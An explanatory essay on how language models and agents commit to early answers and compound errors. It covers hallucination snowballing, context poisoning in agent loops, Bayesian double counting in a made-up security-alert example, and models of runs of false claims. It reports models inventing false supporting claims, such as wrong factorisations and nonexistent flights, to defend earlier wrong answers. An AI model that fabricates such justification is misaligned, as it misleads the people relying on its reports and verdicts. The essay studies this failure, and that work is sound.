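# How language models commit to early hypotheses and compound their errors over many reasoning steps

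## How a model comes to read its own output as evidence

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It said no and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. When they asked about 13 in a separate session, it said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

A language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants run on language models, and so do software agents that carry out longer jobs, such as investigating a suspected break-in on a company's network. In both uses, the model works partly from sentences it wrote earlier, so an early mistake can affect what it writes later.

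### One token at a time

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampling rule picks one, the program adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 such rounds. The probability of a whole reply x₁ … x_T to a prompt c is therefore a product:

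P(x₁, …, x_T | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(x_T | c, x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The text to the right of the bar is the *context*, which the model reads and takes as given when it produces its next token. In every factor after the first, the context includes the model's own earlier tokens.

Sampling adds the chosen word to the text but not the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model puts 55% on a reply that begins with "Yes" and 45% on one that begins with "No". If sampling picks "Yes", the text is the same as it would be if the split had been 99 to 1. The model also cannot delete the word. Models sometimes write that an answer was wrong and give another, but the mistake and the retraction both stay in the text the model reads as it continues.

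### The agent loop

An *agent* is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI uses for its coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model writes a final answer. Researchers usually count one round as one step with three parts: a thought, a tool call and its result. The full record of these steps is the agent's *trajectory*.

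The main example below comes from security work. Computers, applications and network devices write *logs*, which are time-stamped records of events such as a login or the start of a program. Many organisations copy these into a SIEM (security information and event management system), a searchable store of security records from the whole network. Detection rules raise an *alert* when records in the store match a pattern that the security team considers suspicious. Someone then has to decide whether to close the alert or pass it to an analyst. A growing number of products give this decision to an agent, which searches the SIEM through tool calls.

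Such an agent's prompt only grows. Bolin explains that Codex deliberately keeps the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one, because the servers can reuse earlier computation only if the beginning of the text has not changed. When a setting changes mid-conversation, Codex where possible appends a message about the change instead of editing the earlier one. If the model writes at step 2 that a login looks like routine maintenance, that remark will, by default, still be in the prompt at step 40.

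When the context fills up, the methods for freeing space remove evidence more readily than conclusions. Anthropic's *Context editing*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes an option that clears the oldest tool results once a prompt passes a threshold, 100,000 tokens by default, and keeps the three most recent. By default the tool calls stay visible, and this option does not touch the model's prose, so it can remove raw log lines while keeping the model's interpretation of them. A stronger option, compaction, has the model summarise the conversation and replaces the whole history with the summary. The model then continues from the summary "as if it were the original conversation history". Anthropic says compaction is less suitable for tasks that need precise recall of early details, which seems to include many investigations.

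Such failures have occurred in running systems. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes an agent playing Pokémon whose goal list and summaries accumulated misinformation about the game. The report calls this "context poisoning." It could take a very long time to undo, and meanwhile the agent pursued impossible goals. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines an agent in production and attributes all four of its documented fabrications to what the system had put into the context, including outdated alert messages and summaries from earlier days that weren't labeled with their source.

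### Hypothesis, commitment and revision

A *hypothesis* here is a candidate explanation of the evidence, such as "this login was the administrator's". *Commitment* is the point after which a model's steps follow one hypothesis, right or wrong. *Revision* means changing or dropping a hypothesis because of evidence. Commitment is *premature* when it comes so early that it prevents a revision that later evidence justifies.

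Papers define the last of these terms, "premature", differently. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, use it only for settling early when this prevents useful revision, which is the sense used here. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRewind*, apply it to an agent that accepts a claim before gathering enough evidence, and they measure it afterwards as the share of accepted commitments that later evidence invalidated. That measure is practical, but it also penalises an agent for accepting well-supported claims that turn out to be false. If an agent accepted only claims with a 90% chance of being true, about one in ten would still be false.

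Early commitment is a sign that a model's behavior is stable, but it reveals little about whether the answer is correct. Mehta and Datta ran a Llama model ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching, and compared the model's internal activations across the runs at the fourth step. When the activations were more similar, the runs later varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35), so something had settled by then. But the similarity scores for the 62 questions that the agent mostly got right (0.903 on average) overlapped with those for the 21 that it got wrong with a consistent answer (0.932 on average). Much of the correlation also came from the runs having retrieved the same documents.

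An agent that sticks to its first idea may be right to do so. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes three research tasks in which an agent ended up marking as "supported" every hypothesis to which it had given a starting probability above 0.7. The agent may have chosen its starting probabilities well, or it may have kept its favoured hypotheses regardless of the evidence. We would need an outside standard to tell which, because both would produce the same count.

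### A standard for judging persistence

The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply in odds form. For two hypotheses, benign activity (B) and an attack (A), and a piece of evidence E:

P(B | E) / P(A | E) = P(B) / P(A) × P(E | B) / P(E | A)

The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence. The first term on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds by another likelihood ratio, which must be conditioned on the evidence already included.

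This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. An alert reports a night-time login to an administrator's account. Nine past alerts like it were harmless for every one that was an attack, so the prior odds are 9:1 that this one is harmless. The agent finds that the login came from a company-issued laptop, which is twice as likely for the administrator as for an attacker. It writes, "This was the administrator." In a later search, it finds that the account turned off logging on a server and copied a file of passwords, which is 30 times as likely in an attack.

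| Step | Correct count | Own conclusion counted as a clue |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds, benign to attack | 9:1 | 9:1 |
| Company laptop, 2:1 for benign | 18:1 | 18:1 |
| The agent's sentence "This was the administrator" | 18:1 | 36:1 |
| Logging off, passwords copied, 30:1 for attack | 18:30 | 36:30 |
| Probability of an attack | 62.5% | about 45% |

The sentence in the third row should have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The agent wrote it after reading the clue, and given the same text, it would have been equally likely to write that sentence whether the person at the keyboard was the administrator or an intruder. Counting the sentence as a second clue with a ratio of 2:1 is enough to reverse which explanation appears more likely.

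A sensible security team would still want to see an alert with a 45% chance of being an attack, so one slip of this size might do no harm. But agents often restate their working hypothesis. If an agent counts each restatement as another 2:1 clue, five of them bring the odds to 576:30 and the probability of an attack to about 5%, and closing the alert starts to look reasonable.

By the same standard, a model is sometimes right to keep its early hypothesis despite contrary evidence. If the later search had favoured an attack by only 5:1, the correct odds would have been 18:5 in favour of benign activity, a 78% chance, and the model should have kept the administrator hypothesis.

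### Whether models count this way

Treating repeated evidence as new is an error that statisticians and engineers call double counting. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the number of records a model is shown from the number of independent sources behind them. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate how much the two can differ. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three if their errors are independent, as 1.7 if they are moderately dependent (a correlation of 0.3), and as one if they are copies. When an agent restates its own conclusion with the evidence still in view, the restatement is a copy and adds no evidence.

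Telling a model to count every source once can make its answers worse. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed that instruction exactly in all 744 test cases where the reports were independent, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. With the instruction, Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. These tests used outside reports, but the same difficulty arises when an agent rereads its own conclusions. If the tool results behind a conclusion have been cleared, the conclusion is the only remaining trace of that evidence and should count once in its place. If the results are still in the prompt, the conclusion adds no evidence and should not be counted, even though its wording is the same in both cases.

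A model's own words can change its later answers. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed "Yes" or "No" in the model's earlier turn as its answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about chess. The two versions of the conversation differed only in that token. Across 22 open-weight models, it changed the probability of "Yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average, and by 71 points in one very small model.

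The shift was not always towards agreement. Some of this is expected, since calling chess a sport counts against calling it mainly a hobby. But coherence does not explain everything, because in one model the share of question pairs that moved in the same direction rose from 12% to 81% when only the instructions at the top of the conversation changed. The main set-up also asked the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a survey, so an earlier answer was fair evidence about that adult's opinions. Armstrong's result shows that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, but it is weaker evidence that this influence is always a mistake.

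Other work has found the opposite error, with models giving up their own view too easily. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, write Bayes' rule in logarithms and multiply the log prior odds by a weight. The correct weight is 1, a higher weight means the model counts its prior too much, and a lower one means it counts its prior too little. The double-counted column in the table corresponds to a weight of about 1.24. On arithmetic problems where a tool or a user proposed an answer, Kawada and Kellis measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models. At 0.4, the 18:1 in the example would shrink to about 3:1, and the same later evidence would put the probability of an attack near 90%.

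The two findings may be compatible. Kawada and Kellis measured what a model would have answered without the outside proposal, so the model had not written its prior into the conversation. Armstrong's models, by contrast, had an answer in the context.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the written form of evidence should matter. The researchers gave nine models the results of coin tosses, either as a full sequence or as a summary of the counts, then added new tosses to see how far each model's estimate moved. From this they calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. By Bayes' rule, 64 tosses are worth 64 in either form. The models treated them as worth 20 to 53 when given as a sequence and 9 to 151 when given as a summary. Li and colleagues argue that a model holds an answer without the evidence behind it, and works out how much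 weight to give that answer from whatever text it rereads. If this also applies to log files, compaction can make an agent more or less confident in its hypothesis without any new facts.

These models also rely on rereading their own output to do useful work. When the model first wrote the counts into the context in a reasoning step, the 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 tosses in both forms, close to the correct value. The answer followed the written count even when it was wrong.

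### Four failures that are easy to confuse

An early error can do damage in several ways, and experiments on one of them do not automatically bear on the others.

A model may make a false claim to justify an answer it has already given. Researchers can test for this by asking the same model about the claim in isolation. In the example, the agent would invent a log entry, which is worse than counting a real one twice.

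An error may also make later errors more likely even when the model does not go on to justify it. In a long calculation, a wrong intermediate figure is carried into the next line, and a model may be more likely to make mistakes when the text it is continuing already contains them. To detect this effect, researchers compare error rates after correct steps with error rates after wrong ones.

A model resists correction when its context contains contrary evidence and it updates its belief less than Bayes' rule requires. Double counting can cause this, but so can giving the new evidence too little weight.

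A model can collect one-sided evidence only when it chooses what to look at, as agents do. Every calculation it makes from that evidence can still be correct. In the constructed example, an agent that took the administrator hypothesis as settled would never run the search that turned up the copied passwords. It would stop at odds of 18:1 and report a 95% chance that the activity was benign, which is the right figure for the evidence it had.

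## False claims made to justify an early answer

GPT-4 justified its answer that 9677 is not prime by claiming that it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. Zhang and colleagues call this a *snowballed hallucination*, a false claim that a model presents as fact to support an earlier wrong answer but rejects when asked about it in a separate session. GPT-4 also falsely wrote that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. The researchers didn't count this claim as snowballed because GPT-4 repeated it when they asked about it separately.

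The idea comes from this 2023 paper, which tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Both models are now more than three years old. A longer version from 2024 adds several tests and Llama 2 (70B), an open-weight model from Meta.

### When snowballing should happen

Zhang and colleagues predicted the effect for questions with two properties. One is that the reply gives the answer before explaining it. People often reply to yes/no questions that way, and so did the models. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and GPT-3.5 98.40% of the time. To be coherent, the explanation that follows has to support that answer. A security agent prompted to give its verdict before its reasons would work in the same order.

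The other property is that the model cannot work out the answer in one generation step. To produce a token, a model runs the text through a fixed number of layers of calculation, however hard the question is. Some problems, such as following connecting flights across a map, take many steps, each depending on the result of the last. Writing down intermediate results gives the model a fresh pass through its layers for every token and lets it build on what it has written. If it opens with "Yes" instead, it has had only one pass, so on a hard question its answer may be little better than a guess.

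The researchers support this with a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, cannot solve certain problems in a single pass. The proof assumes some widely believed but unproven claims and only applies to inputs above a certain size. It doesn't cover the questions about senators, and it seems to have little bearing on the flight maps in the experiment, where no route has more than two legs. The models' answers improved greatly when they wrote out their steps, which is better evidence that one pass was too few for them, though that result also has problems.

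### The experiment

Each of the three datasets has 500 yes/no questions. Questions in the first ask whether a number is prime, and because every number is a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, the correct answer is always yes. Questions in the second ask whether a given US state ever had a senator who attended a given college. The researchers paired the states with twelve colleges and removed by hand every pair that had such a senator, so the correct answer is always no.

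Each flight question lists twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities named by letters, and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. The flights always form two separate trees of seven cities each, with only the letters shuffled between questions. The starting city is at the top of one tree and the destination is at the bottom of the other, so again the answer is always no.

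Because the researchers fixed the correct answer for each task, a model has to invent something specific to defend a wrong one. If it says that a prime number is not prime, it has to supply factors, and if it says that a senator or a route exists when none does, it has to supply a name or a flight. If the researchers had included composite numbers, there would have been no single supporting claim to check when a model wrongly called one prime.

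The researchers then extracted the false claim from each wrong reply and asked the same model about it in a new session. For primes, GPT-3.5 extracted the proposed factors, and the model being tested answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is 9791 divisible by 13?" For senators, GPT-3.5 extracted the name, and the researchers asked the tested model whether that person had represented the state and whether they had attended the college. The researchers checked 30 extractions of each kind by hand and found no errors. For flights, they extracted the claims themselves, gave the model the full list again and asked whether the invented flight was valid.

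GPT-4 answered 16.6% of the questions correctly on average, and GPT-3.5 answered 39.87%. Whenever a model was wrong, it justified its answer. GPT-4 later rejected 87% of its own false claims, and GPT-3.5 rejected 67%. The table also includes results for Llama 2 and a rerun from March 2024, both from the longer version by Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | Wrong on primes | Wrong on senators | Wrong on flights | False claims later rejected (average) |
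|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 74.8% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5, spring 2023 | 67.8% | 30.6% | 82.0% | 67% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 49.6% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 94% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 98.8% | 52.6% | 76.2% | 93% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 94.6% | 74.2% | 97.0% | 91% |

The averages in the last column give each dataset equal weight and hide large differences between datasets. In 2023, GPT-3.5 rejected 96.6% of its invented flights but only 36.9% of its invented factors. The published counts also contain small errors. For GPT-3.5 on senators, the paper reports 98 rejections out of 153 as 68.6%, but the correct figure is 64%, which would lower that model's average to about 66%.

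The last column gives the "snowball rate", which Zhang and colleagues define on their conference slide as the share of a model's incorrect claims that it can recognise as incorrect. A higher rate does not necessarily mean that a model behaves worse. A model that could never recognise its own false claims would score zero, but it would be worse to have, because asking it again would not reveal any of them.

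### What the fixes achieved

The most effective fix was to append "Let's think step by step" to the question, which makes the model reason before it answers. Over all 1,500 questions, GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 1,251 to 58 and GPT-3.5's from 902 to 141. Most of the remaining wrong answers still contained snowballed claims. In 55 of its 58 wrong answers, GPT-4 made a false claim that it could later reject, which gives the paper's figure of 95%. Over all questions, though, GPT-4's snowballed claims fell from 1,086 to 55.

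The paper reports that an average of 44% of GPT-3.5's mistakes snowballed, but that average includes the prime-number questions, where it made only two mistakes and neither snowballed. Pooling all its mistakes gives 123 of 141, or 87%. In one flight problem, GPT-3.5 wrote that a city had three onward connections when it had two, then listed a nonexistent flight to reach three. Reasoning before answering can therefore move the early mistake into the reasoning instead of removing it.

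The same prompt did nothing for Llama 2, whose average error rate went from 66.7% to 66.9%. It also worked much less well when Zhang and colleagues put three problems into each question, for example three numbers to test or three city pairs to connect. GPT-4 then got 57% wrong and GPT-3.5 60%, even with the step-by-step prompt, and the models could reject most of the false claims they had made. Reading the outputs, the researchers found the models committing early again within each part. (Their printed example asks whether 2171, 2843 and 1289 include a number that isn't prime. They meant all of these numbers to be prime, but 2171 is 13 × 167. If the dataset has more like it, some of the "wrong" answers were right.)

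In the main tests, the models always picked the most likely token. Raising the temperature, which makes a model pick less likely tokens more often, made little difference. At temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, the average error rates of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fell by less than two percentage points.

The 2023 paper only proposed beam search, in which the program keeps several candidate replies and chooses the one with the highest overall probability. The researchers hoped that a reply with a correct opening would win once the wrong ones continued with false supporting claims. They couldn't test this on OpenAI's models, but the 2024 version reports a test on Llama 2 with ten candidates. The error rate fell from 49.6% to 35.2% on primes and rose from 53% to 73% on senators, while the average did not change.

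In both versions of their paper, Zhang and colleagues propose but do not test training models to backtrack, using examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an admission of the error and then the right solution. They hypothesize that models learn to treat whatever they have already written as correct because published text, on which they are trained, rarely preserves writers' corrected drafts. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) instead explains snowballing by association, with false content in the context strengthening the link to a false outcome. Zhang and colleagues' experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

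### Did the model "know"?

The paper states only that GPT-4 "appears to 'know'" that 13 is not a factor of 9677. The slide makes a stronger claim, based on the high recognition rates, that the models have the necessary knowledge. Whether that follows depends on how strongly a "No" in the second session indicates knowledge.

Every claim the models were asked to recheck was false. A prime is divisible only by 1 and itself, so "No" was the right reply to every question about a factor, and to every question about an invented flight. A model that always answered "No" would have scored 100%. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often models agree with their own answers. They faced the reverse problem, because a model that always replies "correct" agrees with itself perfectly. For arithmetic, they solved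 it by having the model write both correct and incorrect answers and then judge them. GPT-4's verdicts matched the kind of answer it had been asked to write 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also found that ChatGPT answered 15 to "what is 7+8?" and then marked "7+8=15" as false. A model can evidently reject a true statement that it has just produced, and without true statements in the test we can't tell how much of the 87% reflects an ability to distinguish true claims from false ones.

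The March 2024 rerun makes this worry more concrete. Over the year, GPT-3.5's error rate on primes rose from 67.8% to 94.6%, so it was answering "No" far more often. It also rejected its own factors more often, with the rate rising from 36.9% to 99.4%. A general drift towards "No" in questions about numbers would produce both changes, though GPT-3.5 may instead have got much better at division and worse at recognising primes.

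That explanation does not carry over easily to the questions about flights and senators, where the model wrongly answers "Yes" and later answers "No" when asked about its supporting claim, so one fixed reply could not account for both. In one case, GPT-4 had claimed that John P. Hale of New Hampshire attended the University of Pennsylvania. Asked separately, it confirmed that he had represented New Hampshire but denied that he had attended the University of Pennsylvania. It also correctly named his college as Bowdoin, which a habit of saying "No" would not explain.

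I think the flights are the best case for the claim that the model had what it needed.

The list of flights was in the context both when the model invented a connection and when it rejected one, so neither step required recalling facts from training. GPT-4 rejected 94% of the flights it had invented, and GPT-3.5 rejected 97%.

It is less exact to say that a model "knows" its false factors are wrong, because writing a factorisation means searching for a pair of numbers that works, while the later question supplies the candidate and asks for one division. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) formalises this difference. It treats a model's verdict on a given answer as its current "belief", whereas producing an answer also involves choosing among all the answers that might be acceptable. By this definition, a model is consistent if it only produces answers that it would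 also accept. Snowballed claims violate that condition, but this doesn't show that the verdict was present and overridden while the model was writing.

The experiment also does not vary the first word alone. Showing that "No" caused the false factorisation would require starting the same reply once with "No" and once with "Yes" and comparing what follows. The step-by-step result gives some support for this cause, but that prompt gives the model more computation as well as changing the order of its reply.

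### What the fixed answers do to the error rates

In 2023, a second group of researchers ran a very similar test on primes. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay responding to that result, added 500 composite numbers and showed that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had shifted in the opposite direction. None of these versions could really tell primes from composites. Because the original test contained only primes, its score mostly reflected which guess a model favoured.

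The same applies to Zhang and colleagues' error rates. An accuracy of 16.6%, far below a coin toss, suggests that GPT-4 had a habitual answer that happened to be wrong, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 would be wrong on an ordinary mixture of questions. Some of the improvement from the step-by-step prompt may also come from a different guess rather than better reasoning. In the essay's example, GPT-4 listed every prime it needed to try, declared that none of them divided the number and concluded that it was prime, without doing any division. That answer would be marked correct on a test made up of primes. Zhang and colleagues likewise noticed correct answers that rested on invalid reasoning.

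The finding that models invent support for wrong answers still holds. Habitual guessing fits it well, because a model that guesses and then explains will have to invent support whenever the guess is wrong.

### Newer models

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) reused all three datasets in a benchmark of 14 models from 2023 and 2024, and told the models to answer yes or no first. GPT-4 was wrong 86% of the time and Llama 3 (70B) 87%. RedPajama 3B, one of the smallest and weakest models tested, had the lowest error rate, 39%, which again appears to be an effect of the fixed answers. Ravichander and colleagues did not ask the models whether their false claims were true, so they repeated only half of the original experiment.

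More recent models probably have fewer wrong answers to justify. In *GraphOmni* (2025), a benchmark of problems on networks, OpenAI's o4-mini was 92% to 99% accurate at judging whether points were connected, depending on difficulty, and GPT-4o was 91% to 96% accurate. Random answers were 66% to 71% accurate. But the networks differ from the flight maps, and the benchmark was not designed to make models answer first. Models trained to reason at length before answering also avoid the original answer-first set-up by default, although *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found them repeating and rationalising false claims within their reasoning.

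It is less clear whether newer models still recognise their own false claims. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a stated property and then judge whether it had that property. One test asked for a correct answer with a deliberately flawed explanation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o scored 1.00 at recognising what it had written, but the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05, so this ability does not always improve with each generation.

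They also found that the more self-consistent models were more likely to reproduce medical errors that doctors had confirmed. A model that applies the same wrong idea when writing and when checking will agree with its own errors, so it will not catch them. Those errors would not count as snowballed under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

*Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested open models that answer questions about images. When the conversation included a false statement the model had generated, performance dropped by at least 31%, and the models made false claims that they would not otherwise have supported. This comes closer to isolating the effect of the earlier text than the original experiment did. *The Hallucination Snowball* studies chains of models in which each works from the previous one's output. The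 strongest model it tested, Qwen3.5-397B, detected 87% of false claims at the first stage and is projected to detect 60% to 65% at the fourth. This result concerns errors passed from one model to another, not a model defending its own answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, reports that in long answers one false claim makes the next more likely, and that this effect grows with model size.

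Nobody seems to have published the full test, in which a model's claims are put back to it in a new session, on models from 2025 or 2026. The high error rates measured in 2023 are a poor guide to current models and were partly due to the choice of questions. The evidence for the behaviour itself is stronger, since several kinds of model have made false claims in context that they would reject, or would not have made, without that context. For an agent that must give a verdict on an alert, the danger is greatest when it writes the verdict before looking at the logs, and when nobody checks the supporting claims in its report against the records.

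## How one false claim raises the chance of the next

If a model makes an error at 5% of its steps, and the errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). With an error rate e, the chance of completing n steps without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows. Some researchers have concluded from this formula that language models are bound to fail at long outputs.

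The best known of them is Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, finds the most-cited version of the argument in a 2022 paper by LeCun and lists its assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Under these assumptions, an error rate of 1% per token halves the chance of a correct text about every 70 tokens. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, discusses a 2024 interview in which LeCun granted that independence is a strong assumption. He kept the conclusion and was still presenting it in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

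The same formula can support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a small gain in accuracy per step lets a model complete many more steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.5% that number rises to 138.

Some defenders of LeCun's conclusion have a better argument, which doesn't assume that errors are independent. In the comments on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, one reader argues that each error makes the next more likely, because the model learned from text that people wrote and its own mistakes take it further from anything it saw in training. If it writes that a chess queen has gone when the queen is still on the board, it can have learned little from chess books about how to continue, because their writers rarely make that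 mistake. Another reader replies that models often write a wrong intermediate answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can also fall as the text grows.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that every token is equally likely to be wrong. It cites a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context, and argues that the errors that matter occur at those tokens. With a 1% error rate on those tokens and none elsewhere, a 1,000-token text would be fully correct about 40% of the time, against 0.004% if every token carried the same 1% risk. If the share stays at 9% as texts get longer, the chance of a fully correct text still decays exponentially, but more slowly. The slower-than-exponential decay in the paper requires the number of important tokens to grow more slowly than the text, which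 is a hypothesis.

### A chain that allows recovery

Miranda suggests dropping the assumption that errors are permanent and using a chain with two states, on track and off track, with some chance of returning. For the claims in a long answer, let p be the chance that a claim is false when the previous one was true, and q the chance that it is false when the previous one was false. If a share f of claims is false in the long run, then f = (1 − f)p + fq, which gives:

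f = p / (p + 1 − q)

Each further claim ends a run of false ones with probability 1 − q, so a run lasts 1/(1 − q) claims on average. With p fixed at 0.1:

| q | Long-run share of false claims | Average run of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 10 |

In all three rows, the chance of writing 20 claims with no false one is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, because q has no effect until the model makes a false claim. So we can use the multiplication argument to estimate how often a text will have no false claims, but it is little help in estimating what share of the claims will be false in a text that has some.

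The long-run false share depends only on the ratio of p to 1 − q, so doubling the chance of recovery lowers it as much as halving the chance of a first error. In the bottom row, either cutting p to 0.05 or raising the chance of recovery from 10% to 20% lowers the share from 50% to 33%.

In this chain, the error rate also rises during a response, even though p and q stay constant. With the values in the bottom row, if the first claim is true, the next claim has a 10% chance of being false. That chance rises to 34% for the fifth claim after the first and 45% for the tenth.

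### What Chakrabarti measured

Chakrabarti estimated these two probabilities for four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, with reasoning mode off. The models wrote long answers to LongFact++, a set of factual prompts, and a Claude model with web search split each answer into claims and checked them. The estimates below use only "mixed" responses, which contain both true and false claims, to exclude topics about which a model knew everything or nothing. The last two columns show the results of applying the chain to his figures.

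| Model size (parameters) | p | q | Relative risk, q/p | Average false run | Long-run false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 5.0 | 79% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 3.1 | 60% |
| 4 billion | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 | 2.5 | 49% |
| 8 billion | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 2.0 | 37% |

Chakrabarti emphasises the relative risk, which rises with each increase in model size because p falls faster than q. But q falls too, so the larger models recover more often and their runs of false claims are shorter. In absolute terms, a false claim raises the risk of the next one by 6 percentage points in the smallest model and by 20 or 21 points in each of the others. The smallest model's relative risk could not have exceeded 1.35, because its p was already 0.74.

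These figures show that false claims cluster, but not that one causes the next, because some material is harder and produces more false claims. If half of all responses had a false rate of 10% and half a rate of 50%, with independent claims within each response, a false claim would make it more likely that the response was a hard one. The relative risk would then be 1.78 even though no claim influenced another. If each response had eight claims, keeping only the mixed responses would lower the relative risk to about 1.2. Chakrabarti's restriction has a similar effect, cutting the relative risk of the 8-billion-parameter model from 2.85 to 1.71, but it can't remove differences in difficulty among the remaining responses or among the facts within one response.

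In work on agents, it is similarly hard to tell whether the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that agent results from METR, a research organisation, fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. He thought this suggested that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes, but by 2026 he thought the risk declined during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, gives a curve that looks like one from a declining risk. Running the same task several times helps, under assumptions that Zhao says can't be verified with the available data.

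To show that earlier errors cause later ones, researchers have to alter the earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues did this with arithmetic. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers, then named one word per turn, and the model had to keep a running total. They rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong and measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

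Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters that were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was entirely correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models continue the pattern in the history, so earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect. The experiment supports the cause that Chakrabarti proposes, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect in factual writing, because keeping a running total is very different from writing a biography, where the next fact may depend on the last one.

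How far an error spreads probably depends on the kind of text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that errors in code mostly stay local, because each part depends on its neighbours, while one early error in a poem can spoil the whole poem. An investigation seems more like the poem, since a mistake about who logged in affects how the model reads every later record.

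Ordinary measures of model quality, such as *perplexity*, which scores how well a model predicts text, can miss this buildup of error. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) examined models of the GPT-2 era and found that perplexity correlated almost perfectly with the average error per step (0.9997) but much less with the error accumulated over a sequence (0.40).

### Disagreement with a stronger model

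In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute false claims to training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training, and later tests that give no credit for "I don't know" reward it for guessing. This mostly explains p, while Chakrabarti's theory concerns what happens after the guess.

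He compares the model with a stronger one, which he calls an oracle. In most of his analyses it is just a larger model from the same family. For each possible next token x, he defines the disagreement as

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M(x) and p_O(x) are the probabilities that the model and the reference give to x after the same text. A positive δ means that the model rates the token more highly than the reference does. Averaging over the tokens the model might write, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

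E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The mean, E[δ], is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Chakrabarti calls the square of this mean the squared bias. He calls the variance of δ "risk", because it is large when the two models disagree much more about some candidate tokens than about others.

The mean also equals H(p_M, p_O) − H(p_M). The first term measures how unlikely the model's choices are under the reference, on average. The second is the model's *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it strongly favours one. Entropy is the only quantity named here that we can compute without the reference.

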